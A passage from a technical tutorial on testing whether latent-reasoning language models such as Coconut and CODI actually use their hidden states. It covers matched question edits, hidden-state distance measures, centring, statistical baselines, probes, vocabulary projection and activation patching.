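Number edits have the opposite weakness if the tester checks only whether the answer changes, as Liu and colleagues did. A model that guesses wildly after any edit would seldom repeat its old answer, so it would seem to be following the problem. The tester should require the same model, on the same problem, to answer 70 for the original, 70 after the tea edit and 75 after the sudoku edit.

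A model that meets this requirement may still process the irrelevant detail extensively before answering. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended substantially more to distracting text in simple arithmetic problems when it answered wrongly. But the paper notes that a model may also attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or even random context slightly lowered the score that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct next token. A shift that small will often leave the answer unchanged, so the tester has to look for it inside the model.

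## Recording the hidden states and scoring their response

For each question, the tester runs the model on the original and on both matched edits, saves the hidden states each time, and measures two distances from the original:

- *R*, how far the states move after the constraint edit
- *I*, how far they move after the irrelevant edit

*R* should be larger than *I* if the states follow the problem, but both numbers depend heavily on which states the tester compares and how the tester defines distance.

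### Which states to record

In a latent reasoning model, the obvious states to record are the six latent states. Each of those positions has a hidden state at every layer, so GPT-2, with 12 layers, gives 72 hidden states to compare. The tester should also record the hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token before the answer, because some models seem to do their reasoning outside the latent states. In an ordinary model, the main states to record are those at the end of the question.

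The tester must leave out the edited token itself. Its hidden state starts as the vector the model looks up for "8" or "9", so it changes even if the model makes no further use of the number.

Tokens before the edit are misleading for the opposite reason. Their hidden states are identical in both runs, so they pull the average distance towards zero. The tea comes before the sudokus in Carmen's problem, so an average over the whole question would include more of these zeros for the sudoku edit than for the tea edit. Using only positions after both edited numbers avoids this.

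*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) averages the hidden states over the whole question at each layer. This is convenient when versions of a question differ in length, but it mixes the edited tokens with the rest. It works better for detecting questions from a model's training data, which is the paper's purpose, than for this test.

### Lining up two runs

When both versions of the question have the same number of tokens, the tester can compare their hidden states position by position. If an edit adds a token, the 40th position may hold a different word in each run, so the tester should match positions by role instead, pairing the last token of one question with the last token of the other and the third latent state with the third latent state. Coconut and CODI always produce six latent states in these experiments, so each one has a counterpart in the other run. If a model writes text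 before its answer, the tester should stop comparing where the two texts diverge, because later states reflect different words.

Matching by role doesn't fully cancel out the extra token, since hidden states also reflect a token's position. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2 and three other older models and found that the few hidden-state dimensions with the most influence on similarity scores correlated strongly with position and punctuation. Shifting every later token by one place could therefore look like a response to the edit, which is another reason to prefer versions of equal length.

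### Two measures of distance

Let *h* be a hidden state in the original run and *h′* the state at the same layer and position after an edit. Two common measures are:

cosine distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *h′*)

normalised Euclidean distance = ‖*h′* − *h*‖ / *s*

Here *s* is the average length of the hidden states at that layer and position across the original questions. Cosine distance measures only a change of direction. If an edit doubled a state's length without changing its direction, the cosine distance would be 0 and the normalised Euclidean distance about 1. Many models rescale each state before a layer uses it, so a change of length alone may matter little, but both measures are easy to report.

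Dividing by *s* is necessary because hidden states often get longer as they pass through the layers. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaced one state in layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector and measured how far the later layers departed from a normal run. Between layers 26 and 35, the normal length of the state rose from 86.2 to 309.2. The plain Euclidean distance nearly quadrupled over the same layers, from 121.8 to 466.7, but the normalised distance rose only from 1.41 to 1.51.

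### Removing what the states have in common

Cosine distance also has a problem, because a large component shared by every hidden state can hide the differences between them. For example, if every state in an imaginary model begins with 10, the states (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 100/109, or 0.92, so they look almost the same. Subtracting the shared 10 leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which have a similarity of 0.

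Real models behave somewhat like this. Timkey and van Schijndel compared random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and found an average similarity of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer. Three of the 768 numbers in each state accounted for 97% of that figure.

An early remedy was to compare each similarity with the average for random pairs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the reasoning: if any two words have an average similarity of 0.99, then a similarity of 0.95 means that two states are unusually different. Centring is the more direct solution. The tester calculates the average state μ over many questions and subtracts it from each state before taking the cosine:

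centred state = *h* − μ

For this reason, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre the states before computing any of the measures in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

The tester needs to subtract a separate average for each layer and latent step. Aswal and colleagues split the variation in GPT-2's latent states into a part that depends only on the step, a part that depends only on the question, and a remainder. For CODI on ProsQA, the step accounted for 89.8% of the variation and the question for 7.4%. If a tester subtracted one overall average from all six steps, the states for two unrelated questions would still have a similarity of roughly 0.9 at the same step. On GSM8K, the step accounted for only 5.6% of CODI's variation, so the choice of average matters less there.

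Centring doesn't affect the difference between two states, because (*h′* − μ) − (*h* − μ) = *h′* − *h*. Normalised Euclidean distance therefore needs no centring, as long as *s* stays the same.

### What centring can hide

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped hidden states from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and compared the groups' averages. Centring reduced their average similarity from 0.362 to 0.002, a typical effect.

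It would be a mistake to conclude from the second figure that the groups are unrelated. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that the average is fixed in advance. If a tester centres *K* vectors on their own average and the results have equal length, the average cosine similarity between them is exactly

−1 / (*K* − 1)

Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the vectors' squared lengths plus the sum of the dot products between different vectors, so these two sums must cancel. With 100 vectors the average similarity is −0.01, and with three it is −0.5, whatever the original vectors were.

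The average should come from a large separate set of questions, because taking it from only the three versions of Carmen's problem would partly force the result.

Centring can also make nearly constant states look varied. In the chess model, it would cut the average similarity between boards from about 0.99 to nearly 0, so differences that may be noise would look like large changes of direction. The tester should check the uncentred states first and keep reporting normalised Euclidean distance, which would stay small in this case.

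Centring can leave some distortion, because a few of the numbers may also vary far more than the rest. When Timkey and van Schijndel left out the three numbers that contributed most to similarity in GPT-2's last layer, the similarities from the other 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities. But when they set individual numbers to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, the numbers that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect.

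They addressed this by standardising the states, which means centring each number and dividing it by its standard deviation. This gives all 768 numbers a similar weight. It can also magnify noise in numbers that hardly vary, so selectivity is more trustworthy if it appears both with and without standardisation.

### A floor and a ceiling

A distance of 0.28 means little without a baseline, which the tester can get by running the same question at least twice. If the model involves no randomness, the distance between runs should be zero apart from tiny rounding differences, and anything larger points to a mistake in the set-up. If the method adds noise or samples words at random, the runs will differ, and the average distance between them is the baseline. A response to an edit is detectable only if it clearly exceeds this baseline.

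The ceiling is the average distance between unrelated questions, measured at the same layer and position. Together they put an edit on a common scale:

scaled response = (distance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The result is 0 when an edit changes the hidden states no more than a repeated run does, and 1 when it changes them as much as replacing the question does. It can exceed 1 because the ceiling is an average.

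Normalised Euclidean distance works best here. With centred cosine distance, the ceiling is always close to 1, for the reason *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* gives, so it doesn't measure how much the states vary. With normalised Euclidean distance, the ceiling in the chess model would be only about 0.14 if the states are similar in length. An edit that moved a state by 0.07 would then have half the effect of changing the whole question, though both movements might be too small to matter.

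### Three possible scores

Researchers have no agreed standard for scoring selectivity. The tester could use any of these definitions, where a bar means an average over questions:

- **Difference of means:** R̄ − Ī
- **Contrast:** (R̄ − Ī) / (R̄ + Ī), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two edits have equal effects
- **Share of questions:** the percentage of questions for which *R* is larger than *I*

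The following numbers are invented to show how the scores work.

| Question | Constraint edit, *R* | Irrelevant edit, *I* | *R* − *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The difference of means is 0.155, the contrast is 0.155/0.405 = 0.38, and three of the four questions favour the constraint edit.

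The contrast is a ratio, so it can be high even when every distance is below the floor. The difference of means avoids this but depends on the scale of the distances, which makes layers and models hard to compare. The share of questions ignores the size of the difference, so question 3, where the irrelevant edit's distance is larger by 0.02, counts as much as question 4. The tester should report the two averages alongside any score and say how they calculated the contrast, because calculating it for each question and then averaging gives 0.36 here instead of 0.38.

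In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) come closest to proposing a standard by turning their four properties into measurements. For separability, they fit a linear map from each question's latent state to a vector representing the meaning of the model's outputs. For two questions from the same task, they then check whether the mapped state for one is closer to its own outputs than to the other's. "Is 13 prime?" and "Is 14 prime?" should pass, even though they differ by only one token. For minimality, they measure how well the model can restate the question from the latent state. These measurements correspond loosely to the relevant and irrelevant edits, but Seddik and Fard don't combine them into a score for matched edits.

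### High selectivity on memorised questions

A model may also respond selectively to a question because it saw that question in training. Gwak and colleagues tested three models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning. For each one, they compared 30 mathematics problems from its training set with 30 newer problems from the AIME 2026 contest. They blanked out key information in each problem and measured the Euclidean distance between the average hidden states before and after. They then compared this distance with the distances for similar problems:

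standardised shift = (shift for this problem − average shift for similar problems) / standard deviation of those shifts

When Gwak and colleagues blanked out key information, hidden states shifted unusually far for problems from the training set. Those states also varied less across paraphrases of the blanked versions. A simple comparison of sensitivity to key facts with sensitivity to wording would give this combination a high score, but here it was a sign of memorisation. For one model, LIMR, a score based on these patterns ranked a training problem above a new one about 80% of the time.

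The two sets of problems came from different sources, so some of the difference may be due to the problems themselves. Blanking out a number also isn't the same as changing it to another valid one. Still, the result is a good reason to write new questions for the edit test, or at least to avoid problems the model was trained on.

### Four questions settle nothing

In the invented example, the constraint edit won on three of the four questions. A sign test gives the probability of a result at least this strong if each edit were equally likely to win. Four questions have 16 equally likely patterns of wins. The constraint edit wins all four questions in one pattern and exactly three in four patterns, so the probability of at least three wins is 5/16, or 0.31. Winning all four would still have a probability of 1/16, or 0.06. With the same proportion of wins, the probability falls to 0.02 for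 15 out of 20 questions and 0.001 for 30 out of 40.

The sign test ignores how large the differences are. To use their size, the tester can run a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some questions will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each question's *R* and *I* together.
3. Calculate the selectivity score for the new sample.
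4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Keeping the pairs together matters because any edit to some questions changes the hidden states a lot, and comparing edits of the same question cancels this out. If the test set contains several edits of one question, the tester should draw them as a group, since they aren't independent.

A bootstrap interval is unreliable when the sample is tiny. With the four invented questions, the bootstrap's 95% interval for the difference of means is 0.035 to 0.27, which excludes zero. But the bootstrap only resamples the same four differences, and only one of them is negative. A standard t-interval, which allows for small samples, runs from −0.07 to 0.38 and so includes zero.

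A bootstrap over questions describes only one trained model, however many questions it includes. The same training method with a different random start might produce a model with different selectivity, and the only way to find out is to test several training runs.

### The cost of searching many layers

With 12 layers and six latent states, a tester can calculate 72 selectivity scores. If none of the states were selective, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would mark an average of 3.6 scores as significant. If the 72 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5%. Neighbouring layers are closely related, which lowers that chance, but reporting only the best of the 72 scores would still be badly misleading.

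The cleanest solution is to choose the layer and positions before looking at the results. A tester who doesn't know where to look can use half of the questions to find the best layer and positions, then test them on the other half.

To test all 72 places, the tester can randomly swap the labels "constraint" and "irrelevant" within each question, using the same swaps at every place, and record the highest score across the places. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance, and the best score with the original labels has to be higher than that.

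Another option is to adjust the individual *p*-values, as Aswal and colleagues do with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank, with a small correction to keep the adjusted values in order. In one set of eight tests on whether removing latent states affected accuracy, the fourth smallest *p*-value was 0.0171, so its adjusted value is 0.0171 × 8/4 = 0.0342, still below 0.05.

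### A faithfulness score without edits

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, propose a way to score hidden reasoning without editing the question. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K problems and combined three measures:

faithfulness = 0.35 × stability + 0.35 × alignment + 0.30 × efficiency

Stability is the average cosine similarity between two runs of the same question, reduced if the similarity varies between layers. It serves as a baseline. A model that ignored the question completely could score perfectly, because its hidden states would be the same every time.

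The published figures for stability are also hard to reconcile. Sahoo and colleagues report an average stability of 0.600 but say that individual problems have similarities of about 0.96 or more. Under their formula, stability can't fall below about 0.88 when similarity averages 0.96 across layers, however much the layers vary.

Alignment compares the number of "reasoning hops" with the number of steps a problem should take. A hop is a layer at which the change in the hidden states' average length is in the top quarter of changes for that problem. About a quarter of the layers will therefore count as hops whatever the model does. Sahoo and colleagues found 7.00 hops with and without written reasoning, and again in a smaller model. With the hop count fixed, the alignment score depends only on the expected number of steps and can be calculated without running the model. In a model with 28 layers,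 a seven-step problem scores 1 and a two-step problem scores 0.46.

Efficiency has a similar flaw. It relies on a depth score that combines the share of layers above the median length, the share of layers with hops, and how much the lengths vary. The first is always about a half and the second about a quarter, so only the last can change much. Over 90% of the depth scores fell within a range 0.01 wide. The score's definition alone could explain most of this narrow spread, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as the model using the same depth for every problem.

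Sahoo and colleagues report 44 confident wrong answers and 249 "lucky guesses" (correct answers with low stability) in the main text, but 0 and 305 in an appendix table. They also report a negative correlation between faithfulness and correctness, even though correct answers had the higher average faithfulness, 0.79 against 0.56. These results can't both be true of the same data, because an answer is either correct or not, and a negative correlation would therefore require correct answers to have the lower average. They acknowledge that their measures lack formal guarantees, and the problems seem serious enough that nobody should use the score to judge faithfulness.

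Another of their experiments is more useful, although it covers only 50 problems. They added noise to one layer at a time and found that the middle layers mattered most, with noise in layer 6 cutting accuracy by about a third. The hidden states were largest in the last ten or so layers, so a tester who chose layers by activation size would have missed the middle ones.

### Large changes that may not affect the answer

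The same mismatch can occur within a single hidden state, because the model may be sensitive to changes in some directions and barely affected by changes in others. To find the sensitive directions in their GPT-2 models, Aswal and colleagues calculated a gradient for each latent state, which shows how a tiny change in each of the state's 768 numbers would affect the model's error in predicting the correct answer. They collected the gradients from many questions and found the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of the gradients' total squared size. The table shows the results averaged over the latent steps.

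| Model and task | Sensitive directions, out of 768 | Their share of the state's length |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 12 | 0.026 |
| CODI, ProsQA | 33 | 0.100 |
| Coconut, GSM8K | 127 | 0.369 |
| CODI, GSM8K | 36 | 0.306 |

For Coconut on ProsQA, the sensitive directions hold much less of a state's length than chance would predict. A random set of 12 directions would typically hold √(12/768), or about 0.125. If an edit wiped out everything in the sensitive directions, the new state would still have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the old one, and a tester would see almost no change. An edit could also rotate the rest of the state by a large angle with little effect on the answer.

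Aswal and colleagues then intervened on these directions. On GSM8K, removing the part of each latent state that lay in the sensitive directions reduced every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no real effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive part made no difference to accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that Coconut doesn't need its latent states there. Yet making that part many times larger changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than doing the same with random directions, so the latent states could still influence the answer.

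A tester can adapt this by measuring *R* and *I* only within the sensitive directions. If the columns of a matrix *B* are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, the distance becomes

‖*B*ᵀ(*h′* − *h*)‖

divided by the average length of *B*ᵀ*h* across the original questions. The tester should find the directions on a separate set of questions and repeat the measurement with random directions of the same number. Selectivity in the sensitive directions is better evidence than selectivity across the whole state, where unimportant numbers may dominate.

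This still doesn't prove that the answer depends on the change. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an edit may cause a large one. On GSM8K, greatly enlarging random directions changed answers about as often as enlarging the sensitive ones, so a large enough disturbance may disrupt the model whatever its direction. The number of sensitive directions also varies a lot between models. In the Llama version of Coconut, Aswal and colleagues found 2 on ProsQA and about 300 on GSM8K.

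The sensitive directions also have no labels. When Carmen's sudokus go from 8 to 9, a large movement along these directions could equally mean that the model updated 40 to 45 or that it updated 40 to a wrong number.

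## Checking that the states change to the right content

To check whether a hidden state has changed to the right number, researchers must decode it before and after editing the question. They use either the model's own output layer, which needs no further training, or a small classifier trained for the purpose.

### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection, also known as the "logit lens", applies the model's output layer to a latent state:

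scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

Here *W* is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model always applies before it. The highest-scoring token is the one the model would have been most likely to write if it had been producing text at that point.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each latent state. For three of their four arithmetic models, these tokens held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. For the Llama model trained with CODI, it took about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share, so a list of ten leaves out much more of what its states contain.

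Each score belongs to a single token, which causes problems with longer numbers. In the watermelon problem, the model seemed to represent 30% as plain 30, while the reference solution used 30/100, and an automatic search for the solution failed. In a problem about recycling cans and bottles, the subtotal 21 was missing from the lists, but 210 and 2100 appeared. These might be garbled versions of 21 or unrelated numbers. Vocabulary projection can also miss information that doesn't correspond to any token.

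### The extra sudoku, state by state

The GPT-2 model trained with Coconut gave unusually clear lists for Carmen's problem. The middle column shows the relevant numbers among the top three tokens for the original question. The right-hand column is a prediction, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't report running this edit.

| Hidden state | 8 sudokus | Expected with 9 sudokus |
|---|---|---|
| First latent state | 3 and 10 | 3 and 10 |
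| Second latent state | 30 | 30 |
| Third latent state | None | No prediction |
| Fourth latent state | 5 and 8 | 5 and 9 |
| Fifth latent state | 40 | 45 |
| Sixth latent state | 30 | 30 |
| Last state before the closing marker | 70 | 75 |

The model seems to gather two numbers, multiply them, and then do the same for the other puzzle. The crossword time appears again in the sixth state, perhaps because the model is about to add it to the sudoku time. Both appearances of 30 should remain after the edit.

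The tester should check whether 45 is the highest-ranked number, not just whether it appears in the list. The lists contain near misses, such as 44 in third place for the fifth state and 74 in third place for the last one. Each list has ten tokens, so the new result could already be in it before the edit.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first looked for reference solutions without editing anything. Their program starts from the answer and works backwards. For Carmen, it finds 70 at the answer, looks for 30 and 40 in the lists for earlier states, and then for the numbers that produced each of them. Every number must appear before the result it helps to produce.

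The program found a complete solution for 65% of the problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, and for 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question. The other three models rarely stored the numbers they were combining, so the program's rates for them were 8% to 17% without the question's numbers and 65% to 71% with them.

A search through many lists of ten tokens could succeed by luck. To measure how often this happens, the researchers searched the lists for five solutions of the same length from other problems. The program found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. This rules out the possibility that almost any solution can be found in the lists, but the baseline is fairly easy to beat because another problem's solution usually involves different numbers. A baseline of wrong solutions that use the question's own numbers would be harder to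 beat.

The search's success rate fell on longer problems, from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones for the GPT-2 Coconut model, and from 85% to 20% for the GPT-2 CODI model.

When the model answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution in its states 24% to 36% of the time. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with $60. Coconut's states contained 40 and, further down a list, 60. But 140 ranked higher, and the model answered 140, as if it had added the allowance instead of subtracting it. Finding the right solution in the states therefore doesn't show that the model followed it.

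### Forward chaining

Forward chaining doesn't need a reference solution, and it uses constraint edits to test each step. It works as follows:

1. Take the top whole number at a latent state as the result of a possible calculation. If the list contains no whole number, move on.
2. List the calculations that would give this result, using two or three numbers and the four basic operations. The numbers can come from the question, from results at earlier states, or from the list at a nearby earlier state.
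3. Choose one calculation and write three edited prompts, each of which changes one number that the calculation depends on.
4. Work out the new result for each prompt, run the model, and check whether the top number at the same latent state is now the predicted one.
5. If too few checks succeed, try the next calculation on the list.
6. Start from the step that gives the model's answer and work backwards, linking each step to the earlier ones whose results it uses. The whole solution counts as verified only if every step does.

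Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualify, because no number may repeat and each must be a single token that vocabulary projection can show. Logic questions are even harder to check, because many steps may share the result "true" or "false".

For the GPT-2 Coconut model, Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified a solution for 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of its three checks, 84% when each step had to pass two, and 67% when each step had to pass all three.

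One successful check is weak evidence. In Ali's medal problem, the wrong calculation, 5 + 22 − 10, passed one of three checks, so it would count as verified under the easiest rule. The strictest rule may be too harsh, because it requires every check to succeed at every step. If each check succeeded independently 95% of the time, a three-step solution would pass all nine checks only 63% of the time. The 67% result is therefore compatible with states that respond correctly to most individual edits.

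The result also depends on which edits the program chooses. When an edit put Izzy 6 medals behind, the Llama CODI model got the combined total wrong. The step that computes this total still passed all three of its checks, so those checks evidently didn't include that edit.

### Wrong answers and other models

When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered incorrectly, it had verified solutions up to 62 percentage points less often than when it answered correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and so miscalculates more often.

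Some of this gap comes from the method, though. Forward chaining includes only calculations that give exactly the decoded number. It could verify Bailey's wrong answer because 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 + 40 = 140 are both valid arithmetic. But if a model multiplied 5 by 8 and got 42, the program would never generate that step, even if multiplying 5 by 8 was the right calculation. Arithmetic errors therefore lower the rate for wrong answers even when the model skips nothing.

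Changing from GPT-2 to Llama reduced Coconut's verification rate by up to 49 points. This fits the earlier finding that the Llama version depends less on its latent states for arithmetic. CODI's rate differed by at most 8 points between the two base models.

A high rate doesn't always mean that the model stored the intermediate steps. A proposed calculation can use three numbers, which is enough to cover a whole two-step problem. A state that held only Bailey's correct answer, 60, could pass because 100 − 5 × 8 = 60, even though the state didn't hold the intermediate result, 40. Carmen's problem is a better test because its solution uses four numbers, too many for one proposed calculation.

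Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their states are so readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may work less well on models whose latent reasoning is less closely tied to natural language.

### When the model reorganises its steps

Forward chaining assumes that a given latent state holds the same quantity after an edit, even if its value changes. Suppose the model works out the sudoku time first when there are 9 sudokus. The second latent state would hold 45 and the fifth 30. The reasoning would be correct, but the checks on both subtotals would fail.

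The assumption has some support. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Cywiński and colleagues, who found that a CODI model tends to store the first two results of a three-step problem in its third and fifth latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also allow for occasional reorganisation by reporting results for one and two successful checks.

A tester could instead accept 45 at any latent state. This would catch steps done in a different order but would also make accidental matches more likely, so the tester should count how often an equally plausible wrong number, such as 35, appears in at least one state.

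### Trained probes

A trained probe can read numbers that span several tokens, as well as information that the output layer doesn't reveal. The tester collects hidden states from many questions with known subtotals, trains the probe to predict a subtotal from a state, and then tries it on new questions.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used probes on a small three-layer CODI model. Each question gives a series of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the model has to compute

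*s*₁ = *x*₁

*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate result is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The answer is 38, the remainder of 29 × 3 + 1 = 88. Each probe is a single matrix that turns a hidden state of 256 numbers into 50 scores, one for each possible value, so guessing is right 2% of the time.

In these two-step problems, probes could decode the intermediate result from all six latent states, with accuracy close to 100% in the model's later layers. Vocabulary projection gave the correct value an average probability of 36% to 71%, but that average includes early layers, where the output layer may work poorly.

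In problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually find only the last one or two intermediate results. They argue that taking remainders can make earlier details unnecessary. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so a model that takes this later step into account doesn't need to distinguish those values. A missing intermediate result may therefore reflect an efficient method rather than a failure to reason.

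### Control tasks

Unlike vocabulary projection, a trained probe may learn to do the task itself. Suppose a latent state holds only copies of 5 and 8. A sufficiently flexible probe could learn that this pair goes with 40 and that 5 and 9 go with 45. Its output would then change correctly after the sudoku edit, even though the model had never multiplied the numbers.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.

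A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the flexible probe was much better at memorising, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about what ELMo's states contain. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its score on the random labels to 80.6% and barely affected its score on the real task.

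Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity". It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The selectivity of hidden states is a different measure, which compares their responses to two edits. A probe could have a large gap even on states that record the cups of tea as clearly as the sudokus.

For Carmen's problem, the tester could assign an arbitrary number to each pair of factors, such as 17 for 5 and 8. If a probe learns these numbers as easily as the real products, it is probably memorising pairs. The tester can also leave 5 × 9 out of the probe's training and check whether the probe still reads 45 after the edit.

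*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. This makes the control a trivial memory test that doesn't look much like language, so the gap between the scores on the real task and the control partly reflects how different the tasks are. The gap still seems useful as a warning about flexible probes, as long as the tester doesn't treat it as an exact measure of how much information the states hold.

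The tester also has to keep related questions together when dividing the data into training and test sets. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) never test a probe on a question that supplied any of its training states. With matched edits, the original question and both edited versions should go in the same set.

### Position and text baselines

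A probe may also succeed by using clues that have little to do with reasoning. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in models that write out their reasoning. Their probes predict what kind of operation a passage performs, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, rather than intermediate results. They compared these probes with classifiers based only on where the passage came in the solution, and with others based only on which words it contained.

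The table gives the probability that each method scores a passage of the right kind higher than a passage of another kind, averaged over eight kinds. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The hidden states predicted the labels better than the text did in every case, but by only 0.04 to 0.10. The words alone could account for most of the probes' apparent success, which comparing the probes only with guessing would not have shown. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5 assigned them, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages.

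In a latent reasoning model, the position baseline would use only a latent state's position among the six. It might still do quite well if one position often holds similar numbers. However, it would make the same prediction whether the question has 8 or 9 sudokus, so it can't pass the edit test. A text baseline that uses the question's numbers could pass, so the probe needs to beat it by a clear margin.

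### Correct content that the model may not use

Dilgren and Wiegreffe present the solutions they decode as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer, without claiming that the model uses them. Their medal example shows why this caution is needed. The verified solution finds Izzy's 17 medals at the third latent state and the combined total of 39 at the fifth. But 39 was already the top number at the second latent state, before 17 appeared. The program found no calculation that explained this early 39, so it left the number out at that step. When the researchers changed Ali's medals from 22 to 23, the new total, 41, again appeared before Izzy's new 18. The model may have computed the total earlier or by another method, with the later states repeating it.

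Liang and Pan found a clearer mismatch in their two-step problems. Their probes could still read the intermediate result at the sixth latent state. But replacing that state with one from a problem with a different intermediate result never made the model give the other problem's answer.

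## Testing whether the answer depends on the changed states

A latent state can change to the right number after an edit and still have no effect on the answer. A tester can check for an effect by copying the latent states from a run on the edited question into a run on the original question and seeing whether the answer changes. This is a form of activation patching, which means replacing part of a model's internal activity during a run.

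### Running the swap

With the version of Carmen's problem that mentions her tea, the steps are:

1. Run the original question, with 8 sudokus. Record the latent states and the answer, 70.
2. Run the edited question, with 9 sudokus. Record the latent states and the answer, 75.
3. Run the original question again, but overwrite each latent state with the one from the same position in the edited run.
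4. Let the model write its answer.

The run that supplies the states is the donor, and the run that receives them is the recipient. If the model computes its answer from the latent states, it should answer 75, even though its input still has 8 sudokus. If it uses only the question, it should still answer 70. Three other swaps are controls.

| Swap | Question in the input | Source of the states | Answer from the states | Answer from the question |
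|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main swap | 8 sudokus | 9 sudokus | 75 | 70 |
| Reverse swap | 9 sudokus | 8 sudokus | 70 | 75 |
| Self-swap | 8 sudokus | The same question | 70 | 70 |
| Irrelevant swap | 8 sudokus, 6 cups of tea | 8 sudokus, 7 cups of tea | 70 | 70 |

The reverse swap helps rule out a bias towards particular answers. A model that tends to give rounder numbers whenever something disturbs it might seem to pass in one direction, but it is unlikely to pass in both. The self-swap checks the tester's code, since putting a run's states back where they came from should reproduce the output exactly. The irrelevant swap measures how often the answer changes when the states come from a question that differs only in unimportant details.

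In Coconut and CODI, each latent state re-enters the model as an input, so the simplest swap overwrites that input. As the model processes the new input, its layers can still use the recipient's question. A more thorough swap also overwrites the hidden states at that position in every layer. If the tester replaces only some of the latent states, the model should recompute the later ones, because they may still hold the result from before the swap.

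### What a swap adds to noise

Random noise can change an answer by disrupting the model's computation. A swap instead uses states that the model produced for a nearly identical question, so if the answer depends on those states, it should change to a specific number, here 75. Disruption could produce almost any number, so repeated answers of 75 would be hard to explain as damage.

This advantage is much smaller on ProsQA. Each question has only two candidate answers, so any disturbance that makes the model switch will produce the "predicted" one. The tester should therefore check that the main swap changes the answer much more often than the irrelevant swap does.

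A successful swap could also mean that the states held only the finished answer, 75. The tester can check this with a donor whose subtotals both differ from those in the original run. With 2 crosswords and 9 sudokus, the subtotals are 20 and 45 and the total is 65. Putting only the state that holds 45 into the original run should give 30 + 45 = 75, which is neither run's original answer.

### Swaps that carry a result across

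In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues swapped single latent states in a CODI model based on Llama. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then every member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The model usually stores 8 in its third latent state and 16 in its fifth.

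The researchers wrote 20 problem templates of this kind and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. They then replaced one latent state at a time with an average from other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. When the values differed, accuracy fell notably only when they replaced the third or fifth state. The same-value average is a very good control because it changes almost everything about a state except the number that should affect the answer.

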